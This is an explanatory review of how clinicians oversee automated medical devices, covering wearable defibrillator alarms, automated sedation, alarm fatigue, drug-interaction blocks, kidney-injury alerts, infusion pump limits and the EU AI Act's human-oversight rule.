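*False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Dang, Lacour and colleagues, 2024) describes the warnings of the ZOLL LifeVest. The vest vibrates silently, sounds a loud siren, and plays a voice message that warns bystanders of the coming shock. The wearer can hold off the shock by pressing a response button. For most patients, doctors had set the response time to 60 seconds for rhythms above 150 to 160 beats per minute and 25 seconds for those above 200 to 210.

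Being able to press the button shows that enough blood is reaching the wearer's brain for the shock to wait, so the wearer doesn't have to diagnose anything. Someone in ventricular fibrillation will soon be unable to press it, and the vest will then deliver the shock. The test fails if a relative presses the button for an unconscious wearer.

Dang and colleagues studied 134 patients at one Berlin hospital, who wore the vest for an average of 72 days. The vest produced 3,019 false alarms in 78 of these patients. About 97% came from disturbed signals, and the rest from harmless or less dangerous rhythms that the software misclassified. Affected patients had an average of 6.1 false alarms a month, compared with 0.28 correct alerts per patient. The number of false alarms varied widely between patients, and a few must have had hundreds.

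No patient in the study received an inappropriate shock. Patients ended 61% of the false alarms by pressing the button, and the rest stopped on their own. Many of the alarms that patients ended might also have stopped before a shock, so the study can't establish how many shocks the button prevented. Patients who had to press it repeatedly often became so stressed that their heart rate rose, and the vest can mistake a fast normal rhythm for a dangerous one.

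Wearers also hold off shocks for real arrhythmias. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* describes a European registry of 781 patients, 22 of whom held off 47 shocks. In 24 of those episodes, the patient had sustained ventricular tachycardia but was alert enough to press the button. A shock in any of these 24 episodes would have counted as "appropriate", though nobody can know whether the patients needed one.

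### The VEST trial

*Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues, 2018) reports VEST, the only randomised trial of the defibrillator vest. The trial enrolled 2,302 people who had just had a heart attack and whose hearts were pumping weakly. The researchers assigned 1,524 of them to the vest plus medication and 778 to medication alone, and followed them for about 90 days.

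| Outcome | Vest | Medication alone | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from an arrhythmia (main outcome) | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.67 (0.37–1.21) |
| Death from other causes | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.63 (0.33–1.19) |
| Death from any cause | 3.1% | 4.9% | 0.64 (0.43–0.98) |

The reduction in arrhythmic deaths could have been due to chance. The evidence for a reduction in all deaths looks stronger, but it was no longer statistically significant after most corrections for multiple comparisons. Deaths from other causes fell by about as much as arrhythmic deaths, which is odd because a shock can't treat heart failure or a stroke. Chance may explain this, or the committee may have misjudged the cause of some deaths.

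The vests raised 57,451 arrhythmia alarms, or about one for every 31 hours of wear. Half of the alarms lasted seven seconds or less. Almost 10% of participants in the vest group had more than 100 alarms. Twenty participants in that group received an appropriate shock and nine received an inappropriate one, so very few alarms led to a shock.

Sixty-nine participants used the buttons to hold off a shock. Three of them received an appropriate shock within a few minutes but died, and a fourth died after a shock 12 hours later. The delay may not have caused these deaths, since other participants died after prompt shocks. But pressing a button shows only that the wearer is conscious at that moment, and a tachycardia he tolerates now may turn into fibrillation two minutes later.

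A wearer who has held off a shock for a real arrhythmia needs a doctor, but VEST had no routine way to alert one. The vest reported arrhythmias to the trial sites and treating doctors only after a shock or a cardiac arrest. Staff could probably have reviewed the recordings of 69 people who held off shocks, though not all 57,451 alarms. With that review, the patient would still decide within seconds whether to hold off a shock, and a clinician would decide within hours whether to change the medication or call the patient in.

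### A safeguard that people take off

Participants wore the vest for a median of 18 hours a day and a mean of 14. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* explains that these figures combine people who were still using the vest on a given day, who wore it for about 23 hours, with a growing number who had stopped using it. Forty-three participants never wore it. Of the 48 people in the vest group who died, only 12 were wearing it at the time.

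Olgin and colleagues also compared time with and without the vest. Arrhythmic deaths occurred at a rate of 0.37 per 100 person-months with it and 0.86 without it, and deaths from all causes at 0.50 and 1.91. By subtraction, the rates for the remaining deaths were 0.13 and 1.05, about eight times as high without the vest. A defibrillator could not have prevented most of these deaths. Sicker patients probably took the vest off, for instance when they went into hospital, so the comparison exaggerates its benefit.

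False alarms may lead some patients to stop wearing the vest. One of the Berlin patients gave it up because of frequent false alarms and then suffered sudden cardiac death. Others stopped for reasons that included discomfort and fear of being mistaken for an assassin. However, Dang and colleagues found that patients with more false alarms wore the vest for more hours a day, presumably because longer wear gives more time for alarms.

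Clinicians can follow a patient's wearing time online and have days to respond if it drops. According to *Multiparameter Monitoring with a Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator*, the German Society of Cardiology advises against continuing with the vest if a patient consistently wears it for less than 20 hours a day despite further training. That rule makes sense only if the doctor has something better to offer, because a patient who wears the vest for 15 hours a day would lose the partial protection it provides.

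### SEDASYS: sedation that depended on an answer

Propofol wears off quickly, which suits short procedures, but the dose that makes a patient drowsy is close to the one that stops their breathing. Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery developed SEDASYS to let teams without an anaesthetist use the drug for bowel and stomach examinations. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* describes how SEDASYS combined measurements of blood pressure, blood oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide and heart rhythm with a test of whether the patient could respond.

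For the test, a handset vibrated while a recorded voice asked the patient to squeeze it. If the patient didn't respond, the system treated this as a sign of too much sedation and reduced the propofol. It could also reduce or stop the drug when breathing weakened, give more oxygen, and tell the patient to take a deep breath. Anthony Doufas and colleagues had found in 2001 that volunteers receiving propofol stopped responding to such prompts before they lost consciousness, so the test could give an early warning.

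SEDASYS and the wearable defibrillator both treat a lack of response as possible unconsciousness, but the defibrillator then delivers a shock, whereas SEDASYS withheld sedation. A deaf wearer who misses the defibrillator's warnings could therefore receive an unnecessary shock, while a patient who ignored the SEDASYS prompt would only become more awake than necessary. An AI supervisor that questions patients needs a default action, suited to the treatment, for when they don't answer.

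In the pivotal trial, published in 2011, Daniel Pambianco and colleagues randomly assigned 1,000 adults having routine examinations to SEDASYS or to the usual sedatives, a benzodiazepine with an opioid. The main measure combined the depth and duration of drops in blood oxygen, so that five percentage points below the limit for ten seconds counted as 50. The average was 23.6 with SEDASYS and 88.0 with the usual drugs. Adverse events affected 5.8% of the SEDASYS group and 8.7% of the other group, and the SEDASYS group recovered faster.

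These results supported the system as a whole, but the two groups received different drugs, so the trial could not separate the benefit of the automation from that of propofol. It also did not compare SEDASYS with its main competitor in many American clinics, an anaesthetist giving propofol. The 496 patients on the system were too few to rule out rare, serious complications. If a complication affects one patient in 1,000, a group of that size has about a 61% chance of having no cases.

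The FDA refused to approve SEDASYS in 2010 but approved it in 2013 for healthier adults, on condition that an anaesthesia professional be immediately available. Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in 2016 after poor sales. The approval condition reduced the savings that clinics could expect, anaesthetists had opposed the product, and some doctors wanted deeper sedation than it was designed to give. It couldn't keep patients deeply asleep because its safeguard required them to answer.

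### Automation bias, lost awareness and fading skills

Besides automation bias and fading skills, the FDA warns of complacency and loss of situational awareness. Suppose an automated pump adjusts a drug to control a patient's blood pressure. A nurse who becomes complacent checks the pump's display less often because she expects no errors. If she loses situational awareness, she no longer has an up-to-date picture of the patient, because she hasn't been adjusting the drug herself.

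Much of the recent evidence comes from diagnosis, so it bears only indirectly on closed-loop devices. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The trial shows that training doesn't eliminate automation bias, though the doctors may have been less careful because no real patients were at risk.

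The best-known recent study of skill loss concerns colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations without AI, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting. But the study was observational, and other changes in the same months, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the decline.

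An older, non-medical experiment is closer to supervising a device. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers carry out flight tasks on a computer while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. A dependable device may therefore have the least attentive supervisors, which is a serious problem for a fallback mode that relies on a clinician noticing a rare fault.

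These experiments don't measure how often a nurse would miss a failing infusion pump. The effect could be larger than in diagnosis, because a doctor reading a scan is looking at it, while someone supervising a pump is usually doing something else. It could also be smaller, because a pump fault can set off an alarm and a wrong diagnosis doesn't. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* mentions concerns that closed-loop devices could give caregivers a false sense of security.

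The FDA suggests practice sessions in which trainees experience automation failures, missing alerts and their own complacency. It also warns that simulations may not reveal all such errors, partly because users' behaviour is hard to predict. If the instructions rely on the user to recognise an unsafe condition and step in, for example by telling staff to watch the patient, the agency wants test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard.

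### How a closed loop can hide deterioration

A device can work correctly and still deprive its supervisor of information, as automatic oxygen control shows. The controller adjusts the oxygen supply to keep a pulse oximeter's reading near a target. In a 2017 trial in emergency departments, Erwan L'Her and colleagues found that patients on automatic control spent 81% of the time in the target range, compared with about half the time when staff adjusted the oxygen.

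The trouble starts when a patient needs more and more oxygen. A standard equation gives the approximate oxygen pressure in the lungs' air sacs at sea level, in millimetres of mercury:

oxygen pressure = 713 × (share of oxygen breathed in) − (carbon dioxide pressure) / 0.8.

A healthy person breathing ordinary air, which is 21% oxygen, has a carbon dioxide pressure of about 40, so the equation gives an oxygen pressure of 150 − 50 = 100. If her breathing weakens until carbon dioxide doubles to 80, the oxygen pressure falls to 150 − 100 = 50. The oximeter reading drops sharply and an alarm sounds. But if a controller has raised the oxygen to 30%, the oxygen pressure is 214 − 100 = 114. The reading looks normal, although she may be drowsy and her blood is becoming acidic.

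A scoring system on the ward may not help much. Britain's National Early Warning Score adds two points for any extra oxygen, however much the patient is receiving. Its oxygen components therefore don't change when the controller raises the flow from 1 litre a minute to 10 and holds the oximeter reading steady. The score also includes breathing rate and alertness, but staff have to measure these and may do so less often when the oximeter reading looks reassuring.

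Masking also shortens the time for a human response. Suppose a patient with pneumonia deteriorates steadily and will need a ventilator after six hours. With a fixed oxygen supply, the alarm sounds after one hour, and the team has five hours to act. With automatic control, the patient's oxygen reading stays on target until the supply reaches its maximum after five and a half hours, and the team has only 30 minutes. Automatic control still helps the patient by preventing low oxygen in the meantime, but only if somebody notices the rising supply.

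The remedy is to monitor the controller's output as well as the variable it controls. The FDA recommends displaying the present and past amounts of treatment, with alarms where necessary, and telling the user when a device has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected. An alarm that sounds when the oxygen supply doubles within two hours would warn the team much earlier. An AI supervisor could look for subtler trends, but it would need the controller's output among its inputs, because this patient would look stable from oximeter readings alone.

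### What software may do without asking

Some proposals let software act alone within fixed limits but require a person's approval for anything beyond them. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for hospital administration, including tasks like arranging a patient's move to a nursing home. An AI drafts an action, and a separate layer of fixed rules approves it, returns it for revision, blocks it or passes it to a person. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them.

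ClinGuard can also reduce the AI's autonomy automatically when its results deteriorate, and the AI must qualify for autonomy separately for each type of task. ClinGuard never approves anything automatically while uncertainty remains unresolved. The evidence so far is a demonstration on stored hospital records, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that ClinGuard benefits patients. Delays also matter less in their setting than in a medical device, because a nursing-home referral can usually wait an hour for a signature.

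*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes staged autonomy, in which an AI gains authority as evidence accumulates. At first the AI only monitors and raises alerts. It may then make recommendations that people review, and finally carry out narrow, well-defined tasks under supervision. The proposal is for systems based on language models, and it suits slow hazards best. An AI that only raises alerts could safely gather evidence about gradual sensor drift, but it would not protect a patient in ventricular fibrillation, because nobody could act on the alert in time.

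*AI-Driven Problem Solving for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Kulothungan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions security monitors that form a "protective shell" around an autonomous system and start countermeasures when its behaviour looks abnormal. In a medical device, these countermeasures would need limits. A workable rule might let software enter a restricted or fallback mode on its own if the clinician has approved that mode for the patient in advance, someone can easily reverse it, and the patient can tolerate it until help arrives.

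Under that rule, the clinician's approval comes months before the event, when there is time to think. Applied to an insulin pump and a pacemaker, it might look like this:

| Proposed action | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Take another reading | Software | No answer needed |
| Lower the cap on insulin corrections | Software, within limits the doctor has set | The lower cap expires after a set time |
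| Switch to the programmed insulin rates | Software | The rates continue and the alert repeats |
| Raise the cap on insulin corrections | Patient or doctor | The old cap stays |
| Put a pacemaker into a mode that only a surgeon can end | Doctor, unless normal pacing has already failed | The pacemaker stays in the mildest mode that still works |

Requiring approval to loosen a limit also protects against intruders and against an AI that has learned a wrong pattern from the patient's data. Restrictions that the software imposes on its own still need an expiry time, because too little insulin for too long is also dangerous.

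### When waiting for approval does more harm

The earlier threshold formula can be extended to show when approval is worth the wait. As before, p is the probability of a real fault, B the benefit of acting on one, and C the harm of acting without one. Let r be the share of needless actions that the reviewer stops, w the share of justified actions that she stops by mistake, and d the harm from the delay when an action is justified. Asking first is better than acting at once if

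(1 − p)rC > p[wB + (1 − w)d].

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents. The right side is the harm from her mistakes and from the delay.

Suppose, with invented values, that the probability of a fault, p, is 60%, that B and C are both 10, and that a reviewer stops 80% of needless actions and 5% of justified ones. Asking first is then better if the delay does less than about 5.1 units of harm, or about half the benefit of acting. If automation bias leads the reviewer to stop only 30% of needless actions, this limit falls to about 1.6. If she stops 80% but the probability of a fault is 90%, it falls to about 0.4, because few actions are then needless.

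For ventricular fibrillation, a delay of several minutes removes nearly all the benefit of a shock, so asking a distant clinician first can't be justified. An hour's delay does little harm when a brain stimulator's signal is corrupted, but asking may still not be worthwhile if continuous stimulation is such a good fallback that switching to it needlessly hardly matters. Approval is most useful when a needless action would do serious harm, the evidence is uncertain and the patient can wait.

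A clinician who has ten seconds to approve an action she can't check has little control over it, which weakens the argument that requiring approval keeps somebody responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a role a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Responsibility belongs more with the people who set the limits in advance and review the record afterwards.

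### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI. Under Article 14, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect unexpected behaviour
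- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A medical device with a human on the loop, who supervises it without approving every action, can comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A stop button does not have to cut off treatment. For a pacemaker, a halt in a safe state would mean that the AI stops making decisions while a simpler mode keeps the heart beating.

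Under the Act, a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale and it either is an AI system or contains one as a safety component. The Act doesn't treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI, so Article 14 wouldn't cover many of the conventional devices described so far, though it probably would cover a learned supervisory layer added to one of them.

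The high-risk duties for medical devices were due to start in August 2027. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

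## Harm from alarms, alerts and blocked orders

A person can oversee a device only if the device can get their attention, usually with an alarm. For decades, hospitals have used automated systems that interrupt doctors and nurses, and researchers have tested some of them in large randomised trials. The systems used fixed thresholds and rules rather than AI. Most also left the final decision to a person, so the trial results apply only partly to a device that acts by itself.

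### Alarm load in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

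Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms that had each signalled one of six abnormal heart rhythms. They compared each alarm with all seven available electrical views of the heart, called leads, and where necessary with blood pressure and oxygen signals. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false.

| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
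| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Slow ventricular rhythm | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient produced 45% of these alarms and could have skewed the average. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

That patient's heartbeats were too small for the monitor to detect reliably in six of the seven leads, but clear in the other. The monitor's software did not make full use of all seven. The same weakness affected other patients. At least one lead showed a visible heartbeat during 91% of the false asystole alarms. Poor signal quality affected only 9% of the false alarms.

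Many correct alarms were also useless. Accelerated ventricular rhythm is fairly slow and well tolerated, and guidelines advise leaving it untreated, yet all 4,361 alarms for it were audible. One patient had long-standing atrial fibrillation and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Other hospitals have similar problems. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false and intensive care nurses had to respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Infusion pumps also produce alarms, and Armistead and colleagues analysed more than 65 million of them in a 2026 study, summarised in IVTeam's *Over 65 million infusion pump alarms analyzed*. Open pump doors and air in the line accounted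 for a larger share of alarms during infusions of antibacterial drugs than during infusions in general. Changing how staff load the pump might prevent these alarms, but better dose limits would not.

### How false alarms lead to missed events

Alarm fatigue means that staff become less responsive to alarms because so many are false or irrelevant. They may react more slowly, silence an alarm without checking the patient, or turn it off permanently. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died at an American hospital after repeated alarms for a low heart rate. None of the staff working that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

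Christopher Bonafide and colleagues gathered more systematic evidence by filming nurses at a children's hospital. They reported in 2015 that nurses responded more slowly the more non-actionable alarms they had been exposed to in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so a busy shift could have caused both the alarms and the delays. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* also cautions that researchers have not established how strongly alarm load affects fatigue, or agreed on how to measure it.

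The effect matters because a monitor protects the patient only if somebody responds. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of dangerous events and staff respond in time to 90% of its alarms. About 89% of the events then get a timely response. If a less sensitive monitor detects 95% of events but sounds fewer alarms, and staff respond in time to 98% of them, that share rises to about 93%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a manufacturer can make patients less safe by making a monitor more sensitive.

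False alarms can also cause staff to miss a technical failure. If interference on the heart signal lasts long enough, the San Francisco monitors stop detecting abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones. They warn staff with a technical alarm, but the units had 791,632 technical alarms that month, most of them silent messages. A nurse who has learned to ignore such messages may not realise that this one means the patient is unmonitored.

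Drew and colleagues examined only events that set off an alarm, so they could count false alarms but not the arrhythmias that the monitors failed to detect.

### Waiting before sounding the alarm

Short delays could prevent many alarms, as they prevented many defibrillator treatments. Drew and colleagues found 502 genuine alarms for ventricular tachycardia, of which 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Among the other 168, only 25 lasted at least ten seconds. Twelve of those lasted at least 30 seconds, and all 12 were life-threatening.

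A ten-second delay would therefore have eliminated 85% of these genuine alarms and still alerted staff to every life-threatening episode. A 30-second delay would have eliminated more, but staff would have lost half a minute in each of the 12 emergencies. Drew and colleagues rejected the longer delay for this reason.

An earlier analysis of stored recordings suggested that lengthening the delay on blood-oxygen alarms from 5 to 15 seconds would cut these alarms by 70%. The recordings couldn't show whether patients would have come to harm during the extra ten seconds, so Drew's group began a randomised trial that combined a 20-second delay with a slightly lower oxygen limit.

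Removing useless alarms one type at a time reduces the total slowly. The San Francisco hospital decided to replace its audible alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm with a silent message, which should eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, or about 1% of the total.

### A block on a dangerous drug combination

An alert that staff can ignore may not prevent an error, so some hospital software refuses to process dangerous orders. Brian Strom and colleagues tested such a block in a randomised trial published in 2010. The block applied to orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding much more likely in people who take warfarin.

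*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the block worked. A clinician who ordered warfarin or the antibiotic for a patient already taking the other saw a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician who wanted to order warfarin could do so after stopping the antibiotic. If the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, the clinician had to telephone the pharmacy. Clinicians could bypass the block without calling only by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, which they did just seven times. Because clinicians could get past the block in these ways, the researchers called it a "nearly" hard stop.

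The trial randomly assigned almost 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to the block or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians in the group with the block did not reorder after 57% of 194 alerts. In the other group, the software recorded 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared, and clinicians did not reorder after 13.5% of them. The block worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, though the groups still differed at the end.

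Each month, the researchers also looked for patients who had gone without treatment they needed. They found four in the group with the block. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. The other two had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and the other by three days. The medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the block from the control group.

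Although there were 8,826 prescriptions, the block affected only 52 patients, and four of them, about one in 13, had needed treatment delayed or omitted. If the difference in success rates per alert also held per patient, the block spared about 23 patients the dangerous combination. It would then have done more harm than good if the average delay was about six times as harmful as one prescription of the combination. That is possible, since many patients who take both drugs never bleed seriously. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because the researchers had not reviewed what happened to the patients who received both drugs.

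Strom told HCPLive, in *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, that hard stops should be used "extremely judiciously" and only where there is no alternative. He gave the example of blocking isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. If that block were needless, she would have acne for a few more days, whereas a needless block on warfarin could lead to a stroke. When a patient on warfarin needs another drug that interacts with it, doctors can instead allow both, lower the warfarin dose and test the patient's blood clotting more often.

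### The kidney-injury alert trial

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors often overlook because it causes no obvious symptoms. Hospital software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) ran a trial to test whether alerting doctors to the injury would help. The alert didn't block anything or recommend treatment.

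Researchers randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to usual care or to an alert for kidney injury. The alert appeared whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened the patient's record. It offered to add kidney injury to the patient's diagnoses and linked to a menu of low-risk tests. Once a prescriber agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the alert stopped appearing to that prescriber for 48 hours. In the usual-care group, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared but displayed nothing.

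The alert slightly changed what doctors did. They recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% in the group without it, and ordered a fluid drip for 38% and 35%. The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% without it, and 8.9% of each group died.

The two hospitals that did not train doctors had very different results from the four that did:

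| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22–2.72) |
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) |

### How far to trust the subgroup

If the alerts caused the extra deaths, they killed about one patient in 14 at the non-teaching hospitals. Wilson and colleagues had some reasons to take this possibility seriously. If the alerts had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered the relative risk of death only to 1.58. The usual-care group's death rate also matched the rate from the two years before the trial, so the difference was not simply due to unusually few deaths in that group.

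However, the researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals and chose to group them by teaching status only after seeing that the results varied. Six hospitals can form 15 pairs, and one pair will always look worst. A crude correction multiplies the probability by 15, raising it from 0.003 to 0.045, which makes the finding borderline. This correction may be too harsh, because teaching status is a natural way to divide hospitals.

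Nobody has found a convincing mechanism for the extra deaths. Wilson and colleagues checked whether extra fluids, drugs, kidney consultations, the type of prescriber or the number of other alerts could explain them, and none did. The alert mostly led to a few more tests and drips, which seem unlikely to nearly double mortality. Overall death rates were equal with and without the alert, so if it caused deaths at two hospitals, it may also have saved lives at the other four, which few people would conclude from these data.

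Wilson and colleagues call the result "hypothesis generating" and say it is too early to attribute it to teaching status. That seems right, and chance probably explains at least part of the difference. Still, the trial was poorly suited to detecting such harm as it happened. An outside board reviewed safety four times but never analysed the hospitals separately. The researchers had also enrolled patients without consent because they assumed an alert carried minimal risk.

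### Later trials and alerts that helped

Earlier and later studies make a general harm from kidney alerts less likely. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a randomised trial from 2024, reviews previous studies in its introduction. A 2015 trial found more dialysis among patients on surgical wards, whereas the 2021 trial found more deaths in non-teaching hospitals. If alerts were harming a particular kind of patient, both trials should have found harm in the same subgroup.

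Seven of the ten non-randomised studies in that review reported better patient outcomes, but the randomised trials were less favourable. Wilson and colleagues mention a before-and-after study of 64,512 patients in which mortality fell from 10.2% to 9.4%, though other improvements in care during the same period could have caused this decline.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with lower mortality, but kidney injury progressed less often in patients with alerts. They also received more dialysis and fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. The extra dialysis could mean that doctors recognised severe cases sooner or that they treated some patients unnecessarily.

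Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues later tested a more specific alert in more than 5,000 patients, in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*. The alert appeared only if a patient with kidney injury was taking a drug that might make it worse. According to The Hospitalist, doctors stopped the problem drugs significantly more often, and outcomes improved in one subgroup. The change in prescribing is the firmer result, and the subgroup benefit deserves the same caution as the deaths in the earlier trial.

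Alerts about prescriptions have a better record overall. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. Most of those that measured patients' outcomes also found a benefit. Besides the delays in Strom's trial, the review describes an alert meant to reduce over-treatment by shortening preventive antibiotic courses after heart surgery. Surgical infections became more common after it was introduced. A system designed to withhold treatment can therefore do harm even when the usual practice is excessive.

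### Soft and hard limits in infusion pumps

Hospital infusion pumps allow a direct comparison between warnings and blocks, because many use both. A nurse selects a drug from the pump's library and enters a dose, and the pump compares the dose with the hospital's limits. If the dose exceeds a soft limit, the pump displays a warning, which the nurse can override. If it exceeds a hard limit, she has to change the dose or cancel the infusion. She can also bypass both limits by using the pump's basic mode, which does not apply the library's limits.

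*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Pumps issued 33 alerts for every 100 infusions that used the drug library. Nurses overrode 93% of soft-limit alerts and 98% of alerts about large changes in rate. *High-alert medication administration and intravenous smart pumps* (Marwitz, Giuliano and Su, 2019) also found that staff overrode most alerts, whatever the type of pump.

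In the larger study, hard limits produced under a tenth of the alerts but 68% of the "good catches", the alerts after which a nurse reprogrammed the pump. Nobody can override a hard limit, so Souza and colleagues counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, even if the dose was right and the limit was wrong. This biases the comparison in favor of hard limits. All the researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

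*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) reports that, over three years, hard limits at a newborn intensive care unit in Cincinnati stopped 160 attempts to exceed the maximum dose, some by a factor of more than 20. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses had probably raised the rate to fill the tubing quickly, because filling it at the normal rate could take an hour, even when a baby urgently needed the drug.

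Soft limits stopped many more infusions in the same unit. Nurses overrode 79% of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum, but they changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after the other alerts. Those doses were generally less extreme, and some may have been correct. Soft limits can therefore lead to a useful number of corrections even when nurses override most of the alerts.

Nurses also used basic mode, which has no dose limits, for 13% of infusions, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they needed.

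In *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors*, Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues (2017) studied five hospitals that added hard limits for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The share of alerts that led to a change rose from 23% to 37%. The average excess over the soft limit fell from 188% to 95%. Any cap will reduce the highest doses, whether or not they are errors, and a patient in severe shock may need an unusually high dose. The study can't establish how often the limits blocked a dose that a patient needed.

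An override may be appropriate. Souza and colleagues had no information about the drugs or patients involved, so they could not judge how many of the overrides were. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of alerts at the prescribing stage, describes a study that did assess appropriateness. In that study, harmful drug reactions followed 1.3 of every 100 appropriate overrides of dose alerts and 5.0 of every 100 inappropriate ones. The overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate were therefore riskier, but most of them did no detectable harm.

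Hospitals can test limits before staff have to work with them. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, researchers programmed pumps correctly and with deliberate errors for two imaginary babies weighing 1 and 3.5 kilograms. The errors included rates two, five and ten times too high, based on a newborn unit's own error reports.

### When the device acts without asking

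A detector that is barely acceptable for alarms may be far too inaccurate to control treatment. Drew and colleagues describe how brushing one's teeth can produce a signal that looks like ventricular tachycardia. A nurse can look at the patient and ignore the alarm, but a device that automatically treated every such signal could deliver an unnecessary shock.

Nurses in the infusion pump study by Souza and colleagues overrode 1.18 million soft-limit alerts. If the pumps had enforced those limits automatically, each override would have become a blocked or altered infusion. Some of the blocks would have prevented errors, but many would probably have withheld a dose the patient needed. Designers should therefore find out why people override a warning before turning it into an automatic restriction.

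Alarm fatigue affects the people a device alerts but not its automatic response, because software reacts to the thousandth alarm as it did to the first. A supervisory layer that sends a message after every mild restriction could make a patient less likely to respond when the layer requests a finger-prick test or has to end automatic control.

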